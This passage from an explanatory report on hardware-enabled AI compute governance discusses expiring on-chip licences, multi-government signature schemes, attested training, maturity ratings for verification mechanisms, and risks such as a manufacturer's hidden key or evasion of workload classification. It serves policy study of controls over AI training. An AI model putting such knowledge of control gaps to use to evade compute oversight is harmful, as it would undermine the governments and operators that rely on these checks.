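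A lapse would do less damage if some basic uses were always permitted. Petrie and colleagues suggest always allowing very small clusters, along with specific workloads that an authority has approved as safe. In the example, a hospital's chat service could continue while the governments argued. But the parties could not reliably correct a mistake in these basic permissions later, and Aarne and Petrie expect early versions of the technology to omit them.

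A tenant with a one-week licence could perform up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations after the governments had changed their minds, which is more than the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. One-day licences would reduce that to 1.7 × 10²⁴, but a cable failure lasting just over a day could stop the run. Petrie favours licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a fallback. Under weekly licences, the 72-hour pause suggested earlier would have to go through the operator, because a refusal to renew might not take effect for a week.

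H could still cut the power after losing a vote. In Petrie's design, a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If the guarantee processors worked the same way, the run would need three new signatures to continue after even a one-minute cut.

### What exists and what remains a proposal

Ansari's April taxonomy rates twenty hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" that only engineering remains, "requires R&D" that there is no working prototype, and "speculative" that there is no clear way to build the mechanism. His September taxonomy applies the same four labels to inference. These are the ratings for the main mechanisms discussed here:

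| Mechanism | Rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records and refusal of service | Currently deployable | Routine at cloud companies |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Needs the host's consent |
| Identity checks on large customers | Near-term | Accounts at single providers, with little sharing between them |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable with honest customers, near-term against evasion | Research results |
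| Attested inference | Near-term | Confidential machines for rent, but not the main AI services |
| Attested training | Requires R&D | Hardware features on single accelerators |
| Location by response time | Near-term | A method that could run on existing chips |
| Expiring licences in the chip | Requires R&D | Published designs |
| Approval by several parties | Speculative | No prototype |

The ratings are one researcher's judgements, although a colleague independently rated seven of the inference mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating. In the September paper, "deployable" means only that a mechanism has a commercial basis, not that it would withstand a determined opponent. Fifteen of the twenty inference mechanisms have such a basis.

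The mechanisms that rival states would need most are generally the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If a fifth of its machines were replaced each year, as assumed earlier, the example cluster would take five years to switch entirely to controlled chips. Until then, the rules would not cover its remaining older chips.

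Governments that want a result sooner can accept inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that access to a site can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, since people can already count chips and install cameras. The problem then becomes political instead of technical, because whoever holds the machines has to let the inspectors in.

### Who would hold the keys

The main objection to remote licensing is political, because whoever can withhold a licence can shut down another country's hospitals, banks and ministries if they run on the chips. The few states that control chip production, above all the United States, would hold this power first. Ansari expects importing states to resist, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such schemes, works with its members' consent and cannot switch off a reactor remotely.

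The usual reply is that governments can share the power. Petrie and colleagues describe licences that need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority or from all of them. If one signature out of five is enough, the chips stop only when all five governments refuse to sign, whereas if all five must sign, any one of them can stop the chips. The parties to the example cluster could require one signature for general use, which would protect H's hospitals from a foreign shutdown, and three for large training. This would need guarantee processors that can tell the two uses apart, because Petrie's simpler circuit would have to treat both the same way. According to Ansari, nobody has implemented a detailed design for shared approval. Open questions include who chooses the signatories, how they manage the keys and what happens when one does not respond.

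Even with shared signatures, if S's company makes the processors, the other four governments have to trust that it has not added a hidden sixth key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) requires that outsiders be able to verify that the system works as described. Aarne and Petrie suggest having independent laboratories take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, if 1,000 devices in a large production run were compromised, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. They also suggest that two rival blocs each build a processor for every chip, and that the chip work only when both processors agree. Neither bloc could then secretly permit a forbidden job, but either might be able to lock the chip by making its own processor disagree.

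States that reject a foreign off-switch might still accept chips that only report how they are used. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than one in which the hardware enforces the rules. If one side broke the agreement, the other could respond at once, whereas a state whose chips were locked into the rules would first have to find a way to unlock them. At the example cluster, the governments would learn of a forbidden run from the reports and would have to stop it by other means, such as ordering the operator to end it, refusing to ship more chips or asking H to cut the power.
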